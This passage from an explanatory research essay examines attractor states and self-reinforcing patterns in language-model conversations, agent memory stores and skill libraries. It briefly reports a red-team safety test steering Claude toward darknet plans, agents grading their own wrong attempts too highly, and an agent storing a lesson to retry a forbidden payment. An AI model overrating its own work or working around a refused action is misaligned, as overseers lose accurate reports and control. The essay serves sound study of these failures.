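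Some researchers forbid such edits as a precaution. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents that had no permission to change SOUL.md, and cites Shambaugh's case as the reason. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the file itself included an instruction that the agent must not modify it. *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for personal agents, does allow users, other agents and automated processes to change SOUL.md. Its developers warn that an agent may gradually become unsuited to its assigned role, and that they have no way of detecting this.

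## Models in conversation with copies of themselves

When a model's persona drifts in a conversation with a user, the user's messages may be the cause. Researchers can rule this out by having two copies of the same model talk to each other, with software passing each copy's reply to the other as if a user had typed it. The same weights then generate every word after the opening message. If such conversations keep ending in similar ways, the model and the text it has already written must be the main cause.

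The experimenters still have some influence on the test, because they write the system prompt and the opening message and decide how long the copies have to keep talking.

### Spiritual bliss

Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 in this way and described the results in the model's May 2025 system card, a report on its behavior and risks. The copies received open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training for it.

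The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations in Anthropic's word count, an average of about 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, but five out of six contained none.

The state also appeared in safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role. About 13% of those conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behavior from Claude. The conversation began with plans for darknet servers and untraceable payments and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

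When Anthropic let the copies end their conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. That stage may occur partly because the software keeps prompting this model for messages after the conversation is over.

Anthropic later compared seven Claude models, with 200 conversations each. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of that comparison, 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss, but none of the newer models' conversations did. Those of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 usually dwindled to exchanges of single emoji. In 55% of its conversations, Claude Mythos Preview ended up in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

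Some newer models still reach bliss. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models talk with a copy of itself for 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the seven, sorted the dialogues into six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. These results don't contradict Anthropic's comparison, which left out Sonnet 4.5 and used a narrower description of bliss.

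### How a small bias could grow

According to one explanation, from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, and the small increases add up over many turns. The essay compares this to image generators repeatedly copying pictures, which usually ends in racial caricature.

The proposal can mean two different things. Let wₙ be the warmth of message n, with 0 as neutral, and suppose that

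wₙ₊₁ = a × wₙ + b

where b is the model's own lean toward warmth and a is how much of the other copy's warmth it returns. With invented values of a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, warmth settles at b/(1 − a), or 5. Each turn removes a tenth of the difference between a cool start and a warm one, so after 30 turns only 4% of it is left. Without the lean, the warmth would die away.

If a is 1.1, each reply intensifies the message it answers, and a difference in starting warmth between two conversations grows about 17-fold in 30 turns. Warmth sustains itself only in this version, where it can keep growing even if b is 0.

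Both versions could produce bliss in nearly every conversation. With a at 1.1 and b at 0.5, warmth grows from any starting value above −5, and almost all conversations would start above that. The frequency of bliss therefore can't show whether earlier warmth leads to more warmth or the model just tends toward warmth at every turn.

Some evidence suggests that warmth builds up even in debates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping, had models argue for and against controversial proposals. The average agreement score, where 1 means full endorsement, rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, and messages became more positive. But when copies of one model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of growing steadily more extreme.

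### A different ending for each model

Ko and Geiping mainly wanted to know whether each model has its own end state. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and zoos. They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared the final replies.

For each model A, they calculated a separation score

S = d²(A, B) / W(A)

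where W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their center, B is the model whose final replies are closest, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between a reply from A and one from B. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take this to mean that each model ends up in a region of its own.

However, the score can't be below 1. If D is the distance between the two centers, then

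d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²

so S is always 1 plus something that can't be negative. Two groups of replies that overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. A low score doesn't prove that the groups overlap, because it also depends on how widely each is spread, but a score above 1 is no evidence that they are separate.

The silhouette is a better measure. It runs from −1 to 1 and compares each reply's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Grouping the final replies by model gave 0.066, which is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032, but this means little because Ko and Geiping had already subtracted most of what replies on the same topic had in common.

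The endings also varied widely within each model. In five of the eight models, conversations on different topics differed more from each other at the last turn than at the first. Each model seems to have a broad tendency rather than a single endpoint like Claude's bliss.

Still, that tendency was fairly robust. The conversations separated by model even when both copies had the neutral role of discussant. Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, which change the tokens the model samples, and the repeats ended in similar regions.

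They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved toward its partner's usual ending:

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Here s_A and s_B are the endings the two models reach with copies of themselves, and m is where A ends up with B. A value of 0 means A has not moved toward B's ending, and 1 means it has moved the whole way. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Some of this movement would appear without any influence, because two runs of the same model end in slightly different places and the formula counts part of that difference as movement toward the partner. But behavior also changed visibly. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more than with their own copies.

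### Paraphrases that alternate

A model can also settle into a cycle when no conversation accumulates at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds:

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ)

where Tₙ is the text after n rounds and P is the model's paraphrasing. Instead of exploring many wordings, the models went back and forth between two. In a sentence about the filibuster, a procedure in the US Senate, GPT-4o mini wrote "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

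Wang and colleagues scored the cycle as 1 minus the average difference between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so an exact two-step cycle would score 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 on English sentences. In a test with longer texts, a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, which would equal a score of 0.32.

The task helps explain the cycle, because a paraphrase has to differ from its source. If the model's most likely paraphrase of A is B, its most likely paraphrase of B may well be A. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the version before the source and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle had three steps.

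Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, but the cycles don't work like repetition loops. In the basic experiment, the model sees only the latest version, so copies can't accumulate in the context window. The cycle persisted even when the researchers alternated between four different models. However, they always continued with the most probable of ten candidates, which made cycles more likely, and choosing at random weakened the effect.

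The cycle also withstood small disturbances. When Wang and colleagues replaced 5% of the text with synonyms after every round, the score fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of a habit, because a process with no lasting traces can also return to its old pattern.

### Agents with nothing to do

A single agent with a memory store can also talk to itself by leaving notes for later. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles. It ended each cycle by writing itself a note that opened the next cycle, and it could also save records and read them back. A human operator answered if the agent sent a message, but usually didn't start a conversation.

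Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three groups. Some agents carried out projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and some philosophized about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 did something different each time.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2. With so little randomness in sampling, repeated runs of a model would be similar whether or not its notes had any influence. Grok 4's variety at temperature 0 is more surprising, though differences in the operator's replies may have contributed.

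One o3 agent spent its ten cycles on algorithms inspired by ants, while a GPT-5 agent built a system for managing knowledge. Training probably explains why both chose a project, but each agent's own notes and earlier messages may better explain why it was still working on the same project several cycles later.

In a follow-up, Szeider gave each model the histories of the others and asked it to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like that of a mature human). These are the average ratings with three of the histories:

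| Model giving the rating | Own history | o3's history | Claude Sonnet 4's history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 |

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly opposite answers depending on the history, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave high ratings with all three histories. The same text can therefore almost determine one model's answer and barely affect another's. The ratings are little evidence of whether the models experience anything. Szeider did not test whether the new model would also have continued the old one's activities.

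### Attractors and habits

An attractor can belong to a process that never changes. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim, and its rolling doesn't make the bowl deeper. A habit needs past behavior to make the same behavior more likely, as when people follow a footpath across the meadow and wear it deeper. The footpath's location therefore depends on the route the first people took.

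This suggests testing whether conversations between copies end alike when their early turns differ. If they do, the model's training explains the end state. If the ending instead depends on accidents in the early turns, the traces those accidents left in the context window explain it.

By this test, Claude Opus 4's tendency toward blissful conversation comes mostly from training. Nearly all the open-ended conversations moved toward bliss, and so did some of the safety tests, even though they began very differently.

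DeepSeek V4 Flash is a less clear case. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that all five of its dialogues that opened with "Hello!" reached bliss, while none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did, even though the system prompt was the same. One message was apparently enough to change the ending, but three dialogues aren't many, and an arithmetic problem is more than a chance variation in the opening because it sets up a different kind of conversation.

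The course of Grok 4.3's dialogues seemed to depend on chance. They all had the same prompt and first message, but each went differently. In one, the copies began with how ideas spread between disciplines and ended up following a flood lawsuit that they had apparently invented. The late messages that Lopez-Sola and colleagues quote all begin "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch", followed by the next hearing or appeal. The copies probably reached the subject by chance and then imitated their own earlier messages, since training is unlikely to have prepared the model for this particular ending.

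Even so, an ending can depend on early accidents without being a habit. A marble on a surface with two hollows comes to rest in one or the other depending on where it starts, but it deepens neither. DeepSeek's greetings and arithmetic problems could be two such starting points. One could test whether repetition strengthens a pattern by letting a conversation settle, continuing it for another 5, 15 or 30 turns, and then inserting the same unrelated message. If repetition does strengthen the pattern, the copies should return to their old subject more reliably after 30 extra turns than after 5; otherwise, the number of extra turns should make no difference.

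Similar endings don't rule out reinforcement either, because training may lead a conversation into bliss and the copies' own messages may then keep it there. One of Qwen3 235B's dialogues looked much like a repetition loop by the end, when both copies' closing messages began with the lines "Forever in the quiet", "Always" and "Yes".

### Where to divide the system

There is an objection to the whole distinction. In a system with habits, present behavior x and lasting marks m affect each other:

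xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ, mₙ)

mₙ₊₁ = G(mₙ, xₙ)

In the simulated robot, x is the sensorimotor state and m is the set of nodes. The nodes change as the robot moves, but the rules F and G do not. If we count the robot and its nodes as one system, that system follows a fixed rule, as the marble does, and its habits are paths through a larger landscape that does not change.

A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the model and its text together are a fixed process with some randomness. The text seems to alter the process only if one treats the model as separate from what it has written. Whether a pattern is a habit or an attractor therefore depends on where one divides the system.

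The objection is mathematically correct, but it applies equally to a brain, whose connections change according to fixed physical laws, and nobody concludes from this that people have no habits. The objection shows that a habit can also be an attractor if we draw the boundary of the system widely enough, but not that all attractors within that boundary are alike.

Changing the marks while leaving present behavior alone would show how these cases differ. Erasing the robot's nodes while it circled the light would remove what had been guiding it. The basic paraphrasing experiment has nothing to erase, because the model only ever sees the latest version. With two copies of Claude in a state of bliss, one could delete every message except the last. If the bliss continued just as strongly, the weights and a single message would be enough to sustain it. If it faded, the earlier messages must have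 been helping to sustain it. None of these studies made that comparison.

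## Stored experience that reproduces its own errors

When a conversation between two copies of a model ends, its context window is lost, but an agent with a memory store can carry a pattern into later sessions. In the example of the reinstalled software library, the agent ended up with two notes of the same fix. It could accumulate copies of a mistake in the same way.

### Similar tasks, similar actions

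Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that save each task and what they did, then retrieve the records of similar tasks as examples. The researchers tested three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote short programs to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. The more a new task resembled the retrieved tasks, the more the agent's action resembled the recorded actions, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

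The correlation could arise without copying, because nearly identical tasks usually call for nearly identical actions. A second experiment with the driving agent gives stronger evidence of copying. For each task, the researchers retrieved the same record as before but replaced the agent's planned path in it with the correct one. The agent immediately did better, so the content of the record affected what it did.

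When the agent stored everything, it fell further behind the corrected version over time. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to error propagation, in which the agent copies a stored error, saves the copy and later copies that. But a larger store also contains closer matches, which the agent follows more strictly, so the gap could have grown even if the share of errors in the store had stayed the same.

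What the agents were allowed to store made a large difference. All of them began with the same 100 or 180 examples. The figures are the percentages of tasks each agent got right:

| What the agent adds to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
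| Attempts that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Remember Me, Refine Me* that agents often did worse when they stored lessons from every attempt than when they stored lessons only from successes.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. This raised the score on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against known answers. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the score from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model sometimes misjudged good records.

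Another rule deleted any hospital record that had gone 200 tasks without being retrieved. This cut the store from 1,012 records to 302 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Because records survive through use, this rule resembles the decay of a habit more closely than a fixed expiry date would. But it also keeps wrong records that are retrieved often enough.

### Agents that grade themselves

Outside the laboratory, an agent rarely has an answer key, so many systems let it grade its own attempts. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, found that agents give their wrong attempts grades that are too high, and that the most overrated ones tend to have the most influence later. They define the influence of record i as

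π(i) × τ(Qᵢ)

where π(i) is the probability of retrieving the record, Qᵢ is its stored grade, and τ is how much the agent trusts a record with that grade. If retrieval favors high grades, an inflated grade raises both factors. If retrieval depends only on similarity, it still raises the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives a trust of 0.2 to a record it knows to be wrong and 0.6 to one it has graded as good. A wrong record with a good grade then has three times the influence it should have.

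This factor describes a single retrieval. Asadolahi and colleagues also modeled an agent that keeps adding new records, and concluded that the store moves toward what they call a corrupted attractor. The damage was limited in a test of database queries, where an agent that graded itself got 54.0% right, slightly more than the 52.4% it got without memory. Lowering suspicious grades raised this to 56.9%.

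### How a faulty lesson can return

Many agents store lessons as well as records. A lesson is general advice that a model infers from one or more records, such as "check the date format before running a query". A lesson can be wrong even if the records are accurate.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 recent models a record of an agent choosing the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the record. A fresh session of the same model was then given the lesson and both tools' long track records, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect varied widely between models. For five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the results ruled out an effect of 10 percentage points or more. The experiment ended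 with the tool choice, so it doesn't show whether the next run would have produced the same bad lesson.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, are concerned with that next step. They distinguish two ways in which a faulty lesson can have lasting effects. In propagation, the agent retrieves the lesson and acts on it. In reproduction, the agent's actions leave records from which a model infers the same faulty lesson again:

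old lesson → action → record → new lesson

A household agent might have the lesson "always look in the fridge first". It would then open the fridge at the start of every task, even when it needs a book. Many of these tasks would succeed anyway. A model that later reads the successful records to find what they have in common will find that they all begin at the fridge, and may well recommend starting there, even if it never sees the original lesson.

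For the same reason, deleting the lesson may not be enough. If S is the set of stored lessons, M the set of records and R the set of lessons that someone deletes, then

S_after = S_before \ R

M_after = M_before

where \ means "without". The records of the agent opening the fridge are still there, and so are any lessons that a model has already inferred from them, unless R includes those too. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the error must return. The agent may never retrieve the affected records, or the software may reject the new lesson.

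Research on deleting private information has run into the same difficulty. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Memory systems often show the model existing memories when it writes new ones, so a detail can pass from one summary to the next. Deleting the original message leaves these copies in place. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) therefore argues that software should track where each message came from and delete everything derived from the unwanted one.

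To describe how a faulty lesson comes back, Wang and colleagues multiply three probabilities:

q × α × η

Here q is the chance that a new lesson draws on records from tasks in which the agent had a faulty lesson in view, α is the chance that the new lesson is then also faulty, and η is the chance that the store accepts it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one new lesson in ten would be faulty, draw on such records, and be accepted into the store.

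This shows that faulty lessons can return, but not that they persist. They would persist only if each one led, on average, to at least one more before it disappeared. With an average of 0.8, 100 faulty lessons would have about 11 descendants in the tenth generation, and with 1.2 they would have about 619. Wang and colleagues note that α is not this average, which they did not measure.

### Ten rounds with and without stored lessons

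If stored lessons cause the trouble, an agent could write lessons when it needs them and discard them after each task. Wang and colleagues built such an agent and call the design Anti-Persistence. It permanently stores only records of what it did and whether it succeeded. For each new task, it retrieves records of similar tasks and either uses them directly or has a model write advice from them. The advice may describe actions to imitate, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. The agent chooses among these options based on which has worked best on similar tasks.

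They compared this with three other designs, which kept only records, only lessons, or both. The tests were ALFWorld's household tasks, an online shop called WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of elementary science experiments described in text. Each agent went through ten rounds. In each round, it attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, and the researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not trained on. They repeated everything three times with each of three models. These are the percentages of test tasks solved after the tenth round:

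| Model and test | Records only | Lessons only | Both | Lessons discarded after use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
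| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Discarding lessons gave the best result in seven of the nine settings, even when compared with four other published methods not shown in the table. Both exceptions were with Gemma. On ScienceWorld, keeping both records and lessons did slightly better, but scores varied so much between repetitions that the difference may be due to chance. On ALFWorld, an older method called Reflexion, which has the agent write reflections on its failures, did better, scoring 98.0%.

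The designs in the table also differ in how they write and choose advice. In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had agents write the same kinds of advice for each task and varied only whether the agents stored it afterward. Llama-4-Scout solved 54.7% of the ALFWorld tasks when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it kept it, below the 29.3% it solved with no memory. On WebShop, the difference for Llama-4-Scout was 12.3 points. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it was 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

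Stored advice clearly did harm here, but not necessarily by reproducing errors. Advice written for one task may fit the next one badly. In another WebShop experiment, GPT-5.5 checked each lesson before the agent could store it, which raised the agent's score from 38.7% to 46.0%. But even checked lessons could make an agent worse. When Wang and colleagues gave them to the agent that normally discards its advice, its score fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

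### Associations between old and new lessons

To see whether harmful lessons produce more harmful lessons, Wang and colleagues traced each stored lesson to its parents, the earlier lessons that were in the agent's context window when it produced the records from which the new lesson was drawn. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

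This is only an association, as Wang and colleagues say. Suppose an agent finds all heating tasks difficult. Any lessons it retrieves for them will be associated with failure, and so will the new lessons it writes from those tasks and retrieves for other heating tasks. Parents and offspring would then both be flagged even if every lesson were correct. The flags also don't identify what is wrong with a lesson, so a flagged parent and its flagged offspring may have no mistake in common. The published figures omit the number of lessons in each group, which makes the 55-point gap hard to assess.

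### Removing or correcting a wrong lesson

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied lessons in which an agent endorses its own mistake. In one example, an airline doesn't let customers use travel certificates to pay for reservation changes. The system rejects such a payment, and the agent concludes that it did things in the wrong order. It then stores advice to reorder the steps and try again, still including the forbidden payment. When agents in a simulated shop wrote lessons about their own attempts and stored them directly, human annotators found this kind of error in 22% of the lessons. They found it in 5% when a different model wrote the lessons from several attempts and two other models had to approve them.

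Zhu and colleagues then selected new shop tasks for which the software retrieved a lesson with a confirmed error. They ran the tasks with the lesson as it was, without it and with a corrected version, leaving the other retrieved lessons unchanged. There were 60 runs in each condition:

| Lesson | Runs that repeat the error | Runs that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
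| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The wrong lesson evidently caused some of the errors, at least in these selected cases, but the agent still made the same mistake in 30% of runs without it. Other retrieved lessons may have encouraged the mistake, or the model may tend to make it because of its training. So if a faulty lesson reappears after being deleted, the agent may have inferred it from records that the old lesson shaped, or it may have made the same mistake independently. Comparing it with an agent that never had the lesson would help distinguish these explanations. Zhu and colleagues froze the memory store during these runs, so their experiment could not show whether the error would have returned to memory.

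### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

A lesson can also influence later ones without the agent ever acting on it, because many systems show the model its existing lessons and let it revise them whenever there is something new to add. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Each puzzle requires working out how one grid of colored squares turns into another. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, updating the lessons after each solution. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the puzzles when shown the lessons.

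Part of this drop may have come from choosing puzzles the model had happened to solve. In a larger and fairer comparison, on 33 puzzles over ten repetitions, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in four newer models, which all improved at first and then declined when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still eight points higher than without memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18%, ten points lower than without memory.

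To find out what was doing the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. They measured accuracy on new puzzles after 400 updates:

| What the model may do | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
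| Add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the full solutions and write no lessons | 76.6 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the model could see its earlier lessons. Hiding them raised accuracy by 20 points, which is direct evidence that old lessons can make new ones worse. However, the effect reversed when the model updated its lessons after every eight puzzles, perhaps because earlier lessons also help a model see where new material belongs. The experiment also doesn't show that the same mistake passes from one lesson to the next. Zhang and colleagues found lessons that merged different kinds of puzzle or had lost their exceptions, so later lessons may have contained new mistakes.

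Error reproduction also differs from the process that Wang and colleagues describe. Their model received correct solutions, so its own attempts at the puzzles had no effect on the lessons. Each text led to the next, as when a model paraphrases its own paraphrases. Error reproduction is more like a habit, which lasts only if it is performed, because the agent has to act on a lesson before the lesson can come back.

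### Outliving a deleted trace

A repetition loop lasts only as long as the single context window it depends on. Agents in a maze kept going back and forth after their first moves had dropped out of the window, but they too would have started afresh in a new session. A memory store removes that limit. The fridge lesson could guide an agent on Monday. If someone deleted the lesson on Tuesday, it would survive only in the records of what the agent did, and the agent could learn it again from them on Wednesday. The simulated robot's habits similarly outlast individual nodes.

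The deletion studies of language models show that information can survive the loss of the record it came from, because other records contain it. The evidence that agents renew a faulty pattern by acting on it is weaker, since it so far shows only an association. If they do renew it, the pattern can outlive the deletion of any single record, which makes it closer to self-sustaining than a loop in one context window.

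## Skill libraries and the effect of repeated retrieval

A faulty lesson may last because an agent keeps acting on it, and a useful procedure might last for the same reason. A skill library is a memory store of reusable procedures that an agent writes and retrieves for later tasks. People usually become more inclined to do something as they practice it. Whether a skill similarly gains influence each time an agent retrieves it depends on how the software chooses and maintains skills.

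### From Voyager to Memento-Skills

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built one of the first skill libraries for a language model. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. GPT-4 sets itself a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a short program to carry it out. If the program fails, GPT-4 revises it using error messages and feedback from the game. Once a second copy of GPT-4 judges the task complete, the software saves the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent tries another task.

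The library indexes each program by a short description. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it, and the software retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match that suggestion and the latest feedback. GPT-4 can write a new program that calls these, so simple skills become parts of complex ones.

Voyager made diamond tools in one of three runs with its library and in none without it. On four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, it averaged 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT, a different agent, couldn't do any of the four on its own but completed three of them at least once with Voyager's library, so a skill can evidently help an agent that has never practiced it.

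Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, describe a more recent design. Each skill is a folder of instructions and code. For each task, software called a router picks a skill, the model follows it, and a judge compares the result with the correct answer. The system then updates the skill's utility:

U = successes / (successes + failures)

After a failure, a model attributes the failure to a skill and rewrites that skill. If the skill's utility has fallen below a threshold after enough attempts, the system creates a new skill instead. The system began with five basic skills and had 235 after training on 788 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in eight subjects.

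Success raises a skill's utility, which sounds like a habit growing stronger. But the router ignores utility. It chooses skill d for request q with probability

π(d | q) = exp(s(d, q) / τ) / Σ exp(s(d′, q) / τ)

where s measures how well a skill matches the request, τ controls how strongly the router favors the best match, and the sum runs over all the skills d′. The router learned its measure of fit beforehand, from artificial requests. A successful skill therefore keeps its wording, but it doesn't become more likely to be the router's next choice.

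### How use can affect later retrieval

Ordinary retrieval by similarity doesn't depend on past use either, so a skill ranks no higher after a hundred retrievals than before the first. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) notes that even systems in which a language model scores each candidate's relevance usually discard the scores. It proposes keeping them to guide later rankings.

Using a stored skill affects later retrieval only if the designers add a mechanism for it. The simplest is to write a new record after each use, as in the example of the reinstalled software library, so that a later search is more likely to find one.

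Another route is to rank records by how useful they have been. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, do this for facts from long conversations. After each answer, the system raises the importance w of the memories it retrieved:

w ← min(1, w + 0.3 × c × d)

Here c is the share of the memory's words that also occur in the answer, and d is smaller for memories further down the ranking. The next ranking uses the score

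s × (1 + 0.1r + w) + 0.3k − 0.05m + 0.05 × √( log(1 + t) / (1 + n) )

where s is similarity in meaning, r is a separate measure of relevance, k reflects shared words, and m is a penalty for repeating what other retrieved memories already contain. The system has answered t questions so far and has retrieved this memory n times. As w rises from 0 to 1, the first term nearly doubles.

Only retrieved memories can gain importance, and importance makes them more likely to be retrieved again. Anand and colleagues recognized this loop and added the last term to counter it by favoring rarely retrieved memories. After 1,000 questions, that term adds 0.13 for a memory that has never been retrieved and 0.02 for one retrieved 50 times. Importance can add as much as 1, so the term does little to offset the advantage of a memory that has high importance and is equally similar to the question.

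A system can also let unused records fade. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave a companion chatbot a rule based on the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is how much of the memory remains, t is the time since the last recall, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and sets t back to 0, which makes the chatbot less likely to forget the memory. After five time units without a recall, the formula gives:

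| Earlier recalls | Strength S | Remaining R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.61 |

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) uses the same curve, but a memory's strength S grows with log(1 + a), where a is the number of times the agent has accessed it. The first nine accesses therefore add as much strength as the next ninety. Importance, confirmation and emotional weight also affect S. The system classes a memory as forgotten when R falls to 0.05, which takes about 3S time units without access.

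Some systems weight a memory by more than how often it has been used. In *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), a memory gains weight if the user approves of an answer based on it and loses weight if the user rejects the answer. Generative Agents, a 2023 system of simulated characters, favors memories that a character has accessed recently, according to *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025).

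Skill libraries more often delete skills for poor performance than for disuse. *Selm* (2026) moves skills with low utility to a "graveyard", where retrieval can't reach them. *SkillForge* (2026) created 132 skills over 200 training steps on ALFWorld's household tasks and retired 32 of them, with a limit of 100 skills at any one time. Such limits can remove a new skill before anyone knows whether it works, so *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects new skills until enough evidence accumulates. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to a rule of use it or lose it. Besides deleting skills that often fail, it tracks each skill's

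inactivity = present task number − task number of last use

and removes skills that have been inactive for too long, with some extra protection for older ones. Whether fading that engineers have programmed makes a trace precarious is a separate question.

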